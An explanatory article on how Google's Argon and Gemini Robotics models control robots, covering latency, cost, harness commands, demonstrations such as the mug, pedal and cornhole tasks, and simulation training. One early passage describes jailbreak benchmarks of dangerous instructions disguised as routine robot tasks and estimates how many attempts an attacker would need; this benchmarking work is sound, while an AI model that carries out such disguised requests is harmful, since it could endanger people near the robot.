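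Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. A workplace would still need separate sensors that stop the motors directly, because a person walking at 1.4 meters a second covers more than a meter between two images on the live stream. Someone could go from outside the limit to touching the robot before ER 2 received another image.

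Some people may also try to make a robot do harm by using a jailbreak, a request worded to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. On November 10, 2026, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public test that contains dangerous instructions disguised as routine robot tasks. The same day, Google reported jailbreak resistance of 99.5% for Argon and 82% for ER 2. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that Google did not say Argon's figure came from ASIMOV-Jailbreak. The new test is still the most likely source.

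By these figures, disguised requests get past Argon 0.5% of the time and past ER 2 about 18% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need four tries for a better-than-even chance against ER 2 and about 140 against Argon. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer tries against either model. The difference is large enough to matter for a robot that takes requests from strangers, such as one in a hotel lobby, but it matters less for a robot in a fenced-off part of a factory, where only a few employees can give instructions.

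Argon probably has this advantage because it is a newer general model. Google DeepMind found that ER 2 complies with Gemini's general safety policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does, so robot training seems to have had little effect on that compliance. A future ER model built on Gemini 4 might therefore inherit much of Argon's resistance.

### Weighing speed against accuracy

Based on ModelIndex.ai's measurements, Argon takes about 3.2 seconds to deliver a hundred-token instruction. Google hasn't published a comparable figure for ER 2, but before Argon came out, it said ER 2 was four times as fast as larger models in general. If that ratio holds for Argon, ER 2 would take about 0.8 seconds.

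For a ten-minute task with 200 decisions, Argon would take 10.7 minutes to produce its answers, and ER 2 would take less than three. At a rough estimate of 1.2 cents a call for Argon and 0.6 cents for ER 2, the task would cost $2.40 with Argon and $1.20 with ER 2. The extra $1.20 may be acceptable for a difficult job, but the robot would stand still for much of the time while it waited for Argon. Planning the next step while the robot moves can avoid some of the delay, provided that step doesn't depend on the result of the current one.

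Argon answers more slowly than ER 2, but it can still save time if it prevents enough mistakes. On ERQA, its error rate is 8.5 percentage points lower than ER 2's. If that gap held on a working robot and each answer took 2.4 seconds longer, Argon would save time overall as long as the average mistake took more than about 28 seconds to correct (2.4 ÷ 0.085). This threshold is only a rough guide because ERQA doesn't measure errors on a working robot.

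Sending Spot to the wrong room could easily waste a minute, so Argon would be the better choice for deciding where to look. A failed grasp may take only five seconds to repeat, so ER 2 would be better for handling it. Argon is also worth the wait when the robot couldn't undo a mistake, such as pouring a liquid into the wrong container. ER 2 is better for watching the pour itself.

Developers face a similar choice within ER 2, because they can set how long it reasons before it answers. Utomo found that Google's documentation recommends the medium setting to reduce delay, while Google's sample code uses the high one. The streaming version can't run code, so analyzing a picture with code requires the slower, non-streaming version.

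Using both models may work better than choosing one. ER 2 can call any function that a developer defines, so a developer could let it send difficult questions to Argon. Spot would then wait a few seconds for Argon when ER 2 couldn't tell which cupboard held the popcorn, but not before every step. This would work only if ER 2 recognized when it was uncertain, an ability that ASIMOV-Agentic measures.

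## Argon moving robots by writing commands

When ER 2 sent Spot to fetch popcorn, Spot's own software worked out the details of each movement. In one of Rao's demonstrations, Argon had to specify many of those details itself to make a small robotic arm stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin in it. Argon chose where the gripper should go and at what angle, and a program connected to the arm carried out each command. The demonstration does not seem to have used a VLA.

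### Standing the mug upright

Rao published the prompt and a video of the arm, but apparently not Argon's replies. The prompt describes the procedure in enough detail to reconstruct a likely run.

On each turn, Argon receives a state file and a picture from the camera on the arm's wrist. The state file gives the gripper's position, the limits of the workspace, the result of the last command and whether the gripper is holding anything. The harness draws measurements on the picture. Yellow numbers mark positions on the table in centimeters, a cross shows where the fingertips will meet, brackets show how far the jaws are open, and a green line shows which way the object points. Argon replies with one sentence about what it sees, then a command for the arm.

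The first command is `look_at`, which moves the camera over the mug. Argon reads the mug's coordinates from the new picture and sends `grasp` with three coordinates and two angles. The first angle, yaw, turns the gripper so its jaws close across the mug rather than along it. The second, pitch, sets whether the gripper comes straight down or at a slant.

Standing the mug up is harder than moving it because the mug has to turn 90 degrees about a horizontal axis. Changing the yaw would only spin it on its side. Argon has to lift the mug and tilt the gripper, probably with `goto`, which accepts pitch and roll angles. It also has to choose a grasp that allows for this tilt, since a grip that works for lifting may leave the mug upside down after the turn or push the gripper's fingers into the table. Once the mug is upright, `place_until_contact` lowers it until its base touches the table.

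Argon then has to look again, grasp the napkin and release it above the mug's opening. If the napkin slips out of the jaws, the state file records a failed grasp, and Rao's prompt includes an instruction to look again before retrying. If the napkin has moved three centimeters, Argon can get its new coordinates from the new picture and use them in the next command.

### What Argon chooses and what the harness handles

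| Part of the job | Harness | Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | Calibrates the camera, draws the grid, converts picture points to table positions | Recognizes the mug and napkin, reads their positions and orientation |
| Grasping | Moves the gripper in, closes it, reports a failed grasp | Chooses the point and the angles |
| Moving | Works out the arm's path and the angle of every joint | Chooses the destination, tilt and order of moves, and can set the speed |
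| Touching a surface | Stops the arm on contact | Chooses when to use this and can set how sensitive it is |
| Correcting errors | Sends a new picture and state file | Judges what went wrong and sends another command |

Here Argon does high-level reasoning and also specifies how the gripper moves. One sample command in the prompt moves the gripper 2.5 centimeters forward and two millimeters down while tilting it three degrees and rolling it five. A planner that only output "put the napkin in the mug" would leave those numbers to another system. Argon still doesn't control the joints directly, and it can't react to a slip until it receives the next picture.

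*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies Argon's method as one in which the code picks a skill, such as grasp or place, and the skill determines how to approach and grasp. That understates Argon's part in the mug demonstration, because Argon chooses the point and both angles for Rao's `grasp` command. But the command does handle the approach path and the closing of the jaws. Fan and colleagues removed such commands from their harness, so their model has to choose every approach and close the jaws itself. They allow it up to 60 requests per task.

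The harness also makes the picture easier to use. A point in an ordinary photograph could lie at many distances from the camera, so the photograph alone doesn't give its position in the room. One of Rao's commands, `deproject`, calculates the position by assuming a height above the table. For a camera looking down at 45 degrees, a two-centimeter error in that height shifts the position by two centimeters, which could be enough for the jaws to miss the edge of a napkin.

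Earlier models depended heavily on this kind of help. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write robot programs for seven simulated tasks. The models succeeded more often when they had more ready-made commands. With only basic commands and a single try, none matched the 88.5% success rate of programs written by experienced human programmers. The models did worse when they were sent a plain camera image after each turn than with text feedback alone, but better when they were sent a written description of what had changed.

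Rao's grid may help for a similar reason, because Argon can read a number instead of judging a distance by eye. Fu and colleagues tested models older than Argon, such as Gemini 3 Pro, so Argon may need less help. A run of the mug task without the grid would show how much it helps, but Rao doesn't seem to have published one.

### Model calls and control steps

Rao's prompt tells Argon to choose one of three levels of detail on its first turn:

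- **Coarse, 2 to 4 calls:** look, grasp, place and finish.
- **Checking before the grasp, 4 to 7 calls:** also stop four centimeters above the table to check that the open jaws are on either side of the object.
- **Fine corrections, 8 to 20 calls:** also adjust the gripper in small steps, with a new picture after each one.

The coarse sequence has four commands but can take as few as two calls, so Argon can evidently send several commands in one call. That sequence covers only one object, while the mug and napkin together need at least seven commands (two looks, two grasps, two placements and a finish), so Argon probably used one of the longer options unless it combined commands.

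A VLA would issue commands far more often than Argon. At the speed ModelIndex.ai measured, Argon takes about 3.2 seconds to deliver a 100-token reply. One of Rao's sample commands moves the gripper at ten centimeters a second, so a 30-centimeter move takes another three seconds, bringing the call to about 6.2 seconds. The first Gemini Robotics VLA sent 50 commands a second, which is about 310 in that time. Its network could produce a new chunk of commands about four times a second.

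| Argon calls | Time at 6.2 seconds a call | VLA commands in that time | VLA chunks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 12 to 25 seconds | 620 to 1,240 | 50 to 100 |
| 4 to 7 | 25 to 43 seconds | 1,240 to 2,170 | 100 to 175 |
| 8 to 20 | 50 to 124 seconds | 2,480 to 6,200 | 200 to 500 |

The chunks are the better comparison because each one is a new response to the camera images. By that measure, the VLA can correct itself about 25 times for each correction by Argon. A VLA also doesn't have to wait between moves. It would send 150 commands per Argon call if only the three seconds of movement were counted.

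Simulator measurements give similar ratios. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) lists three attempts by an AI agent to water a plant. The first ran out of time after 68 calls to the simulator and 10,150 control steps. Another ended after 12 calls and 575 steps, when the agent pulled the trigger while pointing away from the plant. The successful attempt took 164 calls and 12,536 steps, or about 76 steps per call.

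The estimate of 3.2 seconds leaves out any time Argon spends reasoning before it replies, which could be much longer. In *RoboICL* (2026), OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra made 116 calls over five attempts at picking up objects. The calls took 4,192 seconds in total, an average of 36 seconds each. At that rate, 20 calls would take 12 minutes. Rao probably set the limit of one sentence before each command to keep replies short.

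Ready-made commands reduce the waiting because each call produces more movement. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) compares two one-hour runs in which GPT-6 Astra had a robot place crossword pieces. The robot moved for 2 minutes and 40 seconds when the model chose each raw action, and for just over nine minutes when the model used a harness. But the harness didn't make the robot more accurate. In a separate test without retries, the model placed 13 of 20 pieces correctly under direct control and 10 of 20 with the harness, a difference that could easily be chance.

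### Programs that run without the model

Rao's prompt labels the arm's commands "Code-as-Policies Primitives," after a method that Google's robotics researchers introduced in 2022. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed a language model, OpenAI's Codex, a few instructions paired with Python programs, and it then wrote programs for new instructions. Codex worked only with text, so separate detectors found objects in the camera images and gave the program their positions as numbers.

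When told to move right until an apple comes into view, the model wrote a short loop that sets a sideways speed and keeps checking the detector. The robot's computer can repeat that loop many times without calling the model again, so the program is the robot's policy.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in a simulation with colored blocks and bowls. On familiar tasks that required spatial precision, CLIPort did better, with a 97% success rate against 89% for the model-written programs. On unfamiliar tasks, CLIPort almost never succeeded, while the programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks and 62% of the spatial ones. But the programs could use only what the detectors could describe, and the model could adjust only a few settings in each ready-made command. The researchers also couldn't tell in advance whether a program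 would work.

Google applied the idea to its Gemini models in 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the first Gemini Robotics-ER as a model that could combine spatial reasoning with writing code, for example to work out how to grip a coffee mug by its handle. Graesser and Xia published their Gemini 2.5 prompts three months later. Xia had also worked on the 2022 method.

Argon can look at the mug directly, which Codex couldn't, and its `goto` command has eight settings. But in the main loop of Rao's demonstration, Argon looks at a new picture and writes the next command. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) count something as a program only if people can store, edit and reuse it. They use "tool call" for a single command that runs as soon as the model sends it. By that definition, most of the mug demonstration is tool calls, despite the label in the prompt.

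A few fast loops remain inside the harness. For example, `move_until_contact` lowers the gripper until it meets resistance. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) proposes a similar compromise, in which one call runs a complete multi-phase motion and the model decides what comes next.

Having Argon choose commands while the robot works makes the robot slower but lets it handle surprises. A program written in advance can respond only to situations its author anticipated. If the mug rolls behind a box, a program that waits for its detector to find a mug may wait forever, while Argon can see the box and look behind it.

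For repeated jobs, programs written by a model can work very well without the model running. In *ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026), the general model Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for eight tasks on a pair of real arms. It could ask for human demonstrations and test its programs on the robot. The team then froze the programs and ran each one 30 times with no model involved. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, and average times for the tasks ranged from 1 to 2.3 minutes.

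Developing each program took between 0.75 and 2.14 million output tokens, which would cost $15 to $43 at Argon's current price of $20 per million. Calling Argon 20 times during each run instead would cost 24 cents per run, at the earlier estimate of 1.2 cents per call. Writing a program would therefore become cheaper after roughly 60 to 180 runs, not counting input tokens or the time of the people who gave demonstrations. A factory could do that many runs in a day, but a household would probably never repeat a task such as putting a napkin in a mug that many times.

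### Stepping on a pedal with Spot

In Rao's Spot demonstration, Argon had to throw away two soda cans, one behind the robot and one on a table to its left. The bin's lid opened with a foot pedal, so Spot had to press it with one foot and hold a can over the opening with its arm.

Standing on three legs is difficult for Spot because its weight normally rests near the middle of its four feet. When Spot lifts its front-right foot, the other three form a triangle, and the middle of its body lies almost on the triangle's edge. Spot has to shift its weight back and to the left, or it may tip over. Holding the arm out over the bin moves some weight forward again, and pressing too hard on the pedal could push the body off balance.

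Argon practiced first in MuJoCo, a program that simulates physical forces and contacts. It built a copy of the bin with moving parts and used it to try balancing on three legs. Practicing in simulation avoided the risk of a real fall, which could break the arm. Argon then had the real Spot step on the pedal, checked that the hand was centered over the opening, and dropped the can.

Spot has 12 leg joints and six arm joints, but Rao doesn't say whether Argon set any of their angles. Argon was prompted to use a "spot-mobile-manipulation skill," which is probably a package of instructions and code prepared beforehand. Spot's built-in software most likely handled the fast corrections that kept it standing. Rao doesn't describe what the package contained, so it is unclear how much Argon contributed to the success.

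Programs refined in simulation don't always work on a real robot. The ACE-CaP Team tested this by having a model develop programs for plugging in a charger. One program went through ten rounds of refinement in simulation, then failed all 30 trials on the real robot and couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth sensor worked at close range, where the real one didn't. When the model could switch between the simulator and the robot during development, its program succeeded every time. The team developed only one program under each condition, so the exact success rates could change if it repeated the experiment.

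This problem may have affected Argon's practice less. Balancing depends mainly on weight and contact forces, and Spot's manufacturer knows the robot's weight accurately. The pedal's stiffness is less certain because a camera can't measure it. Rao also required checks with the real cameras before the two riskiest moments. The front cameras had to show that the target for Spot's foot was centered on the pedal, and two checking agents had to approve the step and the position of the hand.

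The foot-verifier and the hand-verifier are probably separate sessions of Argon, each answering one question. A separate session doesn't start with the first session's plan, so it may be less likely to assume the plan worked. But the two agents check different things, so neither would catch the other's mistakes. If both run on Argon, they may also misread the same kinds of images.

Models are still unreliable at this kind of checking. Li and colleagues cite FailBench, which tests whether models can tell from images if a robot has succeeded. The best of 13 detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the hand-verifier missed 23% of bad positions, the cans dropped from those positions would still fall outside the bin. The foot is easier to check because the lid stays shut if Spot misses the pedal.

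### Steering a video of robot hands

Argon also steered Gemini Omni, a Google model that generates video. Rao uses Omni as a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. Argon had to get robot hands in the video, rather than a physical robot, to arrange five scattered Scrabble tiles to spell ARGON.

Argon wrote timed instructions, such as for a hand to reach toward a tile at the start and push it two and a half seconds later. Omni generated the next part of the video, and Argon looked at frames from it before writing more instructions. The finished video took 33 steps. The method resembles the mug demonstration, except that Argon looked at generated frames instead of camera images and wrote sentences instead of commands such as `grasp`.

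Rao's prompt required Argon to describe one simple movement at a time, keep unused hands out of the way, and state which parts of the table were empty after a tile had moved. These precautions suggest where Omni tends to go wrong. Without the last one, for example, Omni might leave a copy of the tile in its old place. A physics simulator like MuJoCo calculates contacts from masses and forces, but a video model only has to produce frames that look right, so it can show a tile sliding smoothly even if a real finger would lose its grip.

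The demonstration is evidence that Argon can follow a changing scene and correct its instructions, but weaker evidence that it can control a dexterous hand. Developers might use such videos to compare plans before trying one on a robot, but they would first need to know how often Omni's predictions match real results.

### Success rates from outside Google

Rao doesn't appear to give a success rate for any of the three demonstrations or say how many attempts each video took. Researchers outside Google have tested Argon on other robot tasks, with very different results.

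Argon did best in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), where a system named AMP1 used it to control an arm. It succeeded in 85.6% of 1,200 trials on the RoboLab-120 task set. The automatic checker was sometimes too strict. In one task, it rejected a banana placed on top of the bagels on a plate because the banana wasn't touching the plate. Counting such cases as successes raised the rate to 89.3%.

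In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), Argon passed only 24% of 456 tests, although it was the only agent to open a jam jar with a many-jointed hand. Its pass rate also depended on the program it ran in, at 24% in Google's own Antigravity, 25% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 29% in OpenAI's Codex (a coding program, not the 2022 model of the same name). Part of the difference may come from Google's content filter, which sometimes blocks Argon's replies. When that happens, Antigravity ends the session, while Codex resends the request.

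*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports even lower results for simulated household tasks. Argon completed two of ten tasks in one set and one of ten in another, with up to 24 rounds and an hour for each. In a separate test of plugging in a charger, the plug's final angle was within the limit, but it was 15.94 centimeters from its target when the limit was half a centimeter. Two other models finished at exactly the same distance, so the plug probably never left its starting position.

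These tests used different tasks and commands, so the gap between 85.6% and 10% doesn't measure any single ability. A developer can't assume that a good result with one harness will carry over to another. In the RoboLab-120 trials, Argon failed more often at handling objects than at understanding the task. AMP1 with Argon dropped the target object 13 times and failed to release it three times, but misread the instruction only four times and misidentified an object three times.

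## Argon teaching a humanoid to play cornhole

In the mug demonstration, Argon looked at a new picture after every command and corrected the arm. That doesn't work for throwing, because a throw is over before Argon can reply. For Argon's launch in October 2026, Google showed Argon working out a throw in advance and a humanoid then carrying it out.

Cornhole is a lawn game in which players throw small cloth bags at a sloping board with a hole near the top. Argon started from one video of a person playing. By the end, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid had thrown seven bags in a row into the hole. Google DeepMind and one of its researchers, Norman Di Palo, described the demonstration in online posts. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of Kavukcuoglu's launch announcement, describes the demonstration as an internal test.

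### From the video to the throw

A Taiwanese news report, *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲* (何, 2026), gives the method's name as "Video-to-Sim-to-Real" and divides it into four steps:

1. Argon watches the video, tracks the swing of the person's arm and the release, and maps them onto the robot's joints and hand.
2. It measures the board's position in three dimensions with the cameras in the robot's eyes, then builds a physics simulation that contains the robot's body and the board.
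3. It practices in the simulation, changing the robot's posture and swing until the arm moves through a smooth arc.
4. On the real robot, it watches where each bag lands and moves the release point by a few centimeters.

何 attributes this list to Argon itself, so it may be tidier than what actually happened.

The first step of Google's method has to find movements that suit the robot's own joints and motors, because copying the person's joint angles can produce a different throw. If the robot's arm is 10% shorter than the person's and its joints turn at the same speed, its hand moves 10% more slowly and the bag travels only about 81% as far.

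A video also doesn't show how heavy the bag is or how tightly the person grips it. In video shot at 30 frames a second, a bag moving at nine meters a second travels 30 centimeters between frames, so the moment of release is hard to see too. The video can show the general form of an underhand throw, but the exact speed has to come from calculation and practice.

### How precise the throw has to be

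Cornhole rules set the fronts of the two boards 8.23 meters (27 feet) apart. Google doesn't seem to have published how far Apollo threw, so the regulation distance is only an illustration here.

If a bag lands at the height it was released from, and air resistance is negligible, the distance it travels is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the release speed, θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. At 45 degrees, sin(2θ) equals 1, so a throw of 8.23 meters needs a speed of about 9 meters a second. Because the formula squares the speed, a 1% error in speed changes the distance by about 2%, or 16 centimeters.

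The hole is about 15 centimeters wide, so the middle of a bag aimed at its center can land at most 7.5 centimeters too far or too short. The robot therefore has to keep the error in its throwing speed below half a percent, or about four centimeters a second.

The launch angle matters less, provided it is close to 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, an error of one degree up or down changes the distance by about half a centimeter, compared with about 10 centimeters at 35 degrees. Direction matters more than launch angle, since turning the throw one degree to the side moves the landing point 14 centimeters at any launch angle.

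Real cornhole allows somewhat larger errors because a bag that lands short can slide up the board into the hole. A closer board would also help, since at four meters a 1% speed error moves the landing point by only eight centimeters.

Timing is the other difficulty. The hand moves at nine meters a second, so moving the release point by a few centimeters, as Argon did, means opening the fingers a few milliseconds earlier or later. Argon takes more than two seconds to begin a reply, longer than the 1.3 seconds a regulation throw spends in the air. It could choose the release point before a throw and judge the result afterward, but some faster system had to open the hand at the right moment.

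### The gap between simulation and reality

A robot can make thousands of simulated throws without wearing out its motors or needing anyone to collect the bags. But a movement that works in simulation may fail on the real robot, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Google's simulation, like any other, may misrepresent friction, the mass of objects and the behavior of sensors.

Cornhole has several possible sources of error:

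- **The hand.** A simulated hand may let go instantly, while real fingers take time to open and the cloth may drag against them.
- **The arm.** The motors may not quite reach the commanded speed, especially in a fast swing.
- **The bag.** Its filling shifts in flight, but a simple simulation may treat it as a solid block.
- **The air.** Air resistance could shorten a regulation throw by a few tens of centimeters, and many simulations leave it out.
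- **The board's position.** Suppose the robot has two cameras 6.5 centimeters apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If it matches the two views a quarter of a pixel wrong, it misjudges a distance of 8.23 meters by about 26 centimeters. Knowing the board's true size would reduce this error.

Any one of these could make a bag miss, even if every simulated throw went in. If the motors always run 2% slow, every bag lands about the same distance short, and a single adjustment fixes all later throws. But if the fingers open at slightly different times from throw to throw, the bags scatter, and no fixed adjustment can correct that. Argon's last step could remove a consistent error, but the robot had to be repeatable enough for seven bags to go in.

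### System identification

One way to narrow the gap is system identification, estimating physical quantities such as mass, friction or delay so that a simulation matches the real robot. Google DeepMind and Di Palo include it in their account of the demonstration. Rao similarly says Argon can be used to build "physically calibrated" simulations from a robot's camera images or first-person video.

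An engineer would typically begin by sending the real robot a known command and recording what it does. The engineer then runs the same command in the simulation, compares the results, and adjusts the uncertain quantities until the difference is as small as possible. A common measure of the difference is the sum of squared errors:

E(p) = Σ (measured result − simulated result with settings p)²

The settings p might include the friction in the shoulder and the delay before the hand opens. The engineer then tests the best settings on movements that weren't used to fit them, because a simulation can match a few recordings by luck.

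Suppose the simulation predicts a throw of 8.23 meters, but the real bag travels 7.90 meters. If only the release speed is uncertain, the real speed must be √(7.90 / 8.23), or 98%, of the simulated speed. Argon could enter that figure in the simulation, practice again, and choose a swing about 2% faster.

A late release could also cause the same miss. If the robot's arm is 70 centimeters long, releasing the bag roughly a hundredth of a second late would send it higher and make it land about as short. One landing point isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The angle sensors in the joints could help by measuring how fast the arm moved, and camera images could show how steeply the bag rose.

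If the board stays in one place, the cause of the miss hardly matters, because either a faster swing or an earlier release would get the bag into the hole. But if the board moves, the robot would probably miss again unless the simulation had the correct cause, which would let it predict the right throw for the new distance.

The last step in 何's account, moving the release point, may not be system identification, because it changes the throw rather than the simulation. Argon may have done both, for example by using the early misses to correct the simulation before choosing a new release point. A simple way to find out would be to move the board a meter and have Apollo throw again without practice. Google hasn't shown how well the skill holds up when conditions change.

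### Whether this counts as zero-shot learning

A zero-shot task is one that a model does without training on examples of it. Rao uses the term for the mug demonstration, but it only partly applies to cornhole.

As far as Google has described it, nobody trained Argon on recordings of robots throwing bags, and no one had to teleoperate Apollo through a throw. In that sense, Argon had no prior training on the task. But it did have the video as an example, and it practiced throws in simulation and on the real robot. Many roboticists also use "zero-shot" for a skill learned in simulation that works on a real robot without further adjustment. Argon's throw doesn't meet that standard, because Argon adjusted the release point after seeing real bags land.

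Argon learned the throw from practice as well as from one video. The practice probably changed numbers in a program, such as the speed of the swing and the moment of release, rather than Argon's own network.

The claim that the robot learned from one video also leaves out that Google had already trained Argon on an enormous amount of other material and that Apollo already had software to run its joints. Argon's earlier training almost certainly included the rules of cornhole and the formula for a thrown object's path. The demonstration is therefore closer to an engineer's first attempt at programming a throwing machine than to a child's first attempt at a game.

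### What seven in a row can show

Seven successes are impressive for a target this small, but they are consistent with a wide range of success rates. If each throw has the same chance p of going in, independent of the others, the chance of seven in a row is p⁷. That is less than 1% for a robot that hits half its throws and 48% for one that hits 90%.

If the team had decided in advance to make exactly seven throws, the result would rule out success rates below about 65% at the 95% confidence level. But Google hasn't released full figures for the attempts before the streak. If the team kept throwing until it got a streak, the robot's success rate could be much lower.

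| Success rate per throw | Chance that 7 throws all go in | Chance of 7 in a row somewhere in 30 throws | Chance of 7 in a row somewhere in 50 throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 10% | 17% |
| 70% | 8% | 55% | 76% |
| 80% | 21% | 84% | 96% |
| 90% | 48% | 99% | more than 99% |

A robot with a 70% success rate would therefore probably produce a run of seven within 30 throws. This doesn't mean that Google picked out a lucky streak. If the early throws were practice and the team then fixed the settings, it would be reasonable to exclude the practice throws from the success rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing when the practice ended and the result of every later throw.

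The throws were probably not independent either. Once a robot has the right settings for one board, it can repeat nearly the same movement, so a first success makes the next one more likely. The streak is good evidence that Apollo could repeat a precise throw, but because all seven throws may have used the same settings, it is much weaker evidence that Argon could quickly work out a different one.

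### Which system moved the robot

Google credits Argon with teaching the throw but doesn't seem to have published what software ran on Apollo during it. It could have been a tuned trajectory, meaning a fixed series of joint positions with a set time for opening the hand. Or it could have been a network trained in the simulation, which would read the robot's sensors and choose new movements during the swing.

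The trajectory seems more likely, because the news report describes changes to the posture, the swing and the release point, all of which an engineer could store as a few numbers. Changing the release by a few centimeters is also easy in a trajectory, while a trained network would usually need more training or a special input. But the report is too short to confirm this, and a team could combine the two, with a network controlling the body and a fixed timer opening the hand.

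Apollo also needed a controller to keep it balanced. A fast arm swing pushes the rest of the body in the opposite direction, and if the torso turns by one degree at the moment of release, a regulation throw lands 14 centimeters to the side. Argon responds far too slowly to make these corrections. Apptronik's own control software or a controller that Google trained in simulation could have made them, but Google hasn't said what it used.

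A Gemini Robotics model could also have taken part. Parada had announced the whole-body VLA for Apollo 2 in July, more than two months before the demonstration. That model could have picked up each bag and moved the arm to its starting position.

The VLA is less likely to have controlled the throw itself. The first Gemini Robotics VLA, from 2025, sent 50 commands a second, and a hand moving at nine meters a second covers 18 centimeters between commands. Unless a faster controller timed the release, the bag could leave the hand far from the right point. Google's VLAs have also learned mainly from teleoperation, and an operator would struggle to demonstrate a fast, accurate throw by remote control. But Google hasn't published the July version's command rate, so this is only an inference.

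If the VLA moved the arm, the demonstration would show a general model coaching a robot model. If Argon's program and an ordinary controller moved it without the VLA, the demonstration would show a general model teaching a humanoid a fast skill without any robot model, which would be a stronger result for Argon.

### Earlier work with Eureka and DrEureka

Researchers had already been using language models to train robots in simulation for several years. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behavior during reinforcement learning. A reward function for cornhole might add points when the bag lands close to the hole and subtract points when the robot falls over.

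GPT-4 received the simulator's code for the task and a short description of the goal, then wrote several reward functions. The researchers' system trained a policy with each one and gave GPT-4 a summary of the results so it could write better functions. The final reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. One simulated hand learned to spin a pen. Because everything took place in simulation, the gap between simulation and reality didn't affect the results.

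*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to real robots. GPT-4 again wrote the rewards, but it also chose ranges for physical settings such as friction and mass. The training program repeatedly picked new values from those ranges, so the policy had to work in many slightly different simulations. This technique, called domain randomization, differs from system identification, which estimates the one set of values that matches the real robot.

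Domain randomization suits walking better than throwing. A walking robot can sense its foot slipping and correct itself on the next step, so one policy can handle many kinds of floor. A throwing robot can't correct a bag after letting go. A swing that puts the bag in the hole with accurate motors will miss if they run 2% slow, so the robot has to find out how fast its motors run. This would explain why Argon needed real practice throws, while DrEureka's policies, including one that had a four-legged robot balance and walk on a yoga ball, went onto the real robots without further training.

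| Part of the work | Eureka | DrEureka | Cornhole demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the task | A person, in words | A person, in words, with safety instructions | A video of a person playing |
| Building the simulation | People | People | Argon |
| Scoring the practice | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Unpublished |
| Setting the physical quantities | People | GPT-4, as ranges | Argon, as estimates |
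| Adjusting on the real robot | None, since there was no real robot | None | Argon |

The biggest change is that Argon wrote the simulation's code itself, while GPT-4 worked inside simulations that people had already written, including models of the robot and the objects around it. Argon may still have started from an existing model of Apollo's body, which manufacturers often have. 何 reports that the whole process took hours, compared with the weeks it usually takes to build a simulation by hand.

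The older projects provided better evidence, however. *DrEureka* compared its walking policy with one that used rewards and settings designed by people, and its own policy walked 34% faster and 20% farther on real terrain. Google hasn't published a similar comparison of cost or speed for Argon. A useful one would give the same video and robot to a team of engineers and to Argon, then count the hours of work and real throws each needed before the bags went in reliably.

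## Gemini Robotics 2.5 in training and in a car factory

Argon prepared one kind of throw for one robot in the cornhole demonstration. Google also used Argon to help develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA it released in November 2026. Argon's slow replies matter far less in this role than when it moved an arm itself, because a VLA learns its skills before deployment and can run without Argon once trained.

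### Practice in digital twins

Collecting training data for a VLA by teleoperation is slow, because a person has to control every attempt and then put the objects back. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, 3,000 attempts take 50 hours. EconoTimes reports that Google named unpredictable real-world conditions and the need for large amounts of physical data among the main difficulties in robotics.

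Argon can supply some of this data from simulation. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Argon builds a digital twin of a real scene from pictures and generates thousands of varied practice runs. Google combines these runs with demonstrations on real robots, which helps the VLA adapt to new scenes and objects more quickly.

One of Google's test tasks was closing the lid of a black toolbox. A twin of the toolbox would need the right shape, hinge position, lid weight and friction. Argon could then vary the scene. Ten positions for the box, ten starting angles for the lid and ten kinds of lighting would give 1,000 different runs. A simulator can record images and movements in the same form as a teleoperated session, so the VLA can learn from both.

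Google also doesn't seem to have explained what controls the simulated robot. Argon could write a program that reads the lid's exact position from the simulator, which a real robot can't do. Or Google could have an existing VLA attempt the task many times and keep the successful runs. But a VLA that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 20 attempts for each usable run. The older model in Google's tests never closed the toolbox, so for this task Google probably needed a program or human demonstrations first.

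The simulated pictures have to be realistic too. If simulated metal never shines, a reflection on a real part may cause the network to make errors. Mixing in real demonstrations should reduce this problem, since they include images from real cameras. Simulated practice will probably work better for rigid objects such as toolboxes than for cloth, because folds are hard to calculate accurately.

Rao adds that Argon can build a simulation from a paper sketch. A sketch can show where objects are, but usually not what they weigh or how slippery they are. Argon would have to guess these properties from similar objects, so sketches are probably more useful for adding variety than for copying a particular workplace.

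### Finding the cause of a failure

Argon also uses videos of robots at work to infer why an attempt failed, according to 智东西. It then tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. Rao lists both activities among Argon's uses in research.

Suppose a robot pushes the toolbox lid and the lid stays open. The hand may be pushing too close to the hinge, since a push halfway between the hinge and the front edge needs twice the force of a push at the edge. The hand may also have let go too early, or the lid may have caught on a tool inside the box. Each problem needs a different fix. More demonstrations of pushing at the front edge would help with the first problem, but not with a tool blocking the lid.

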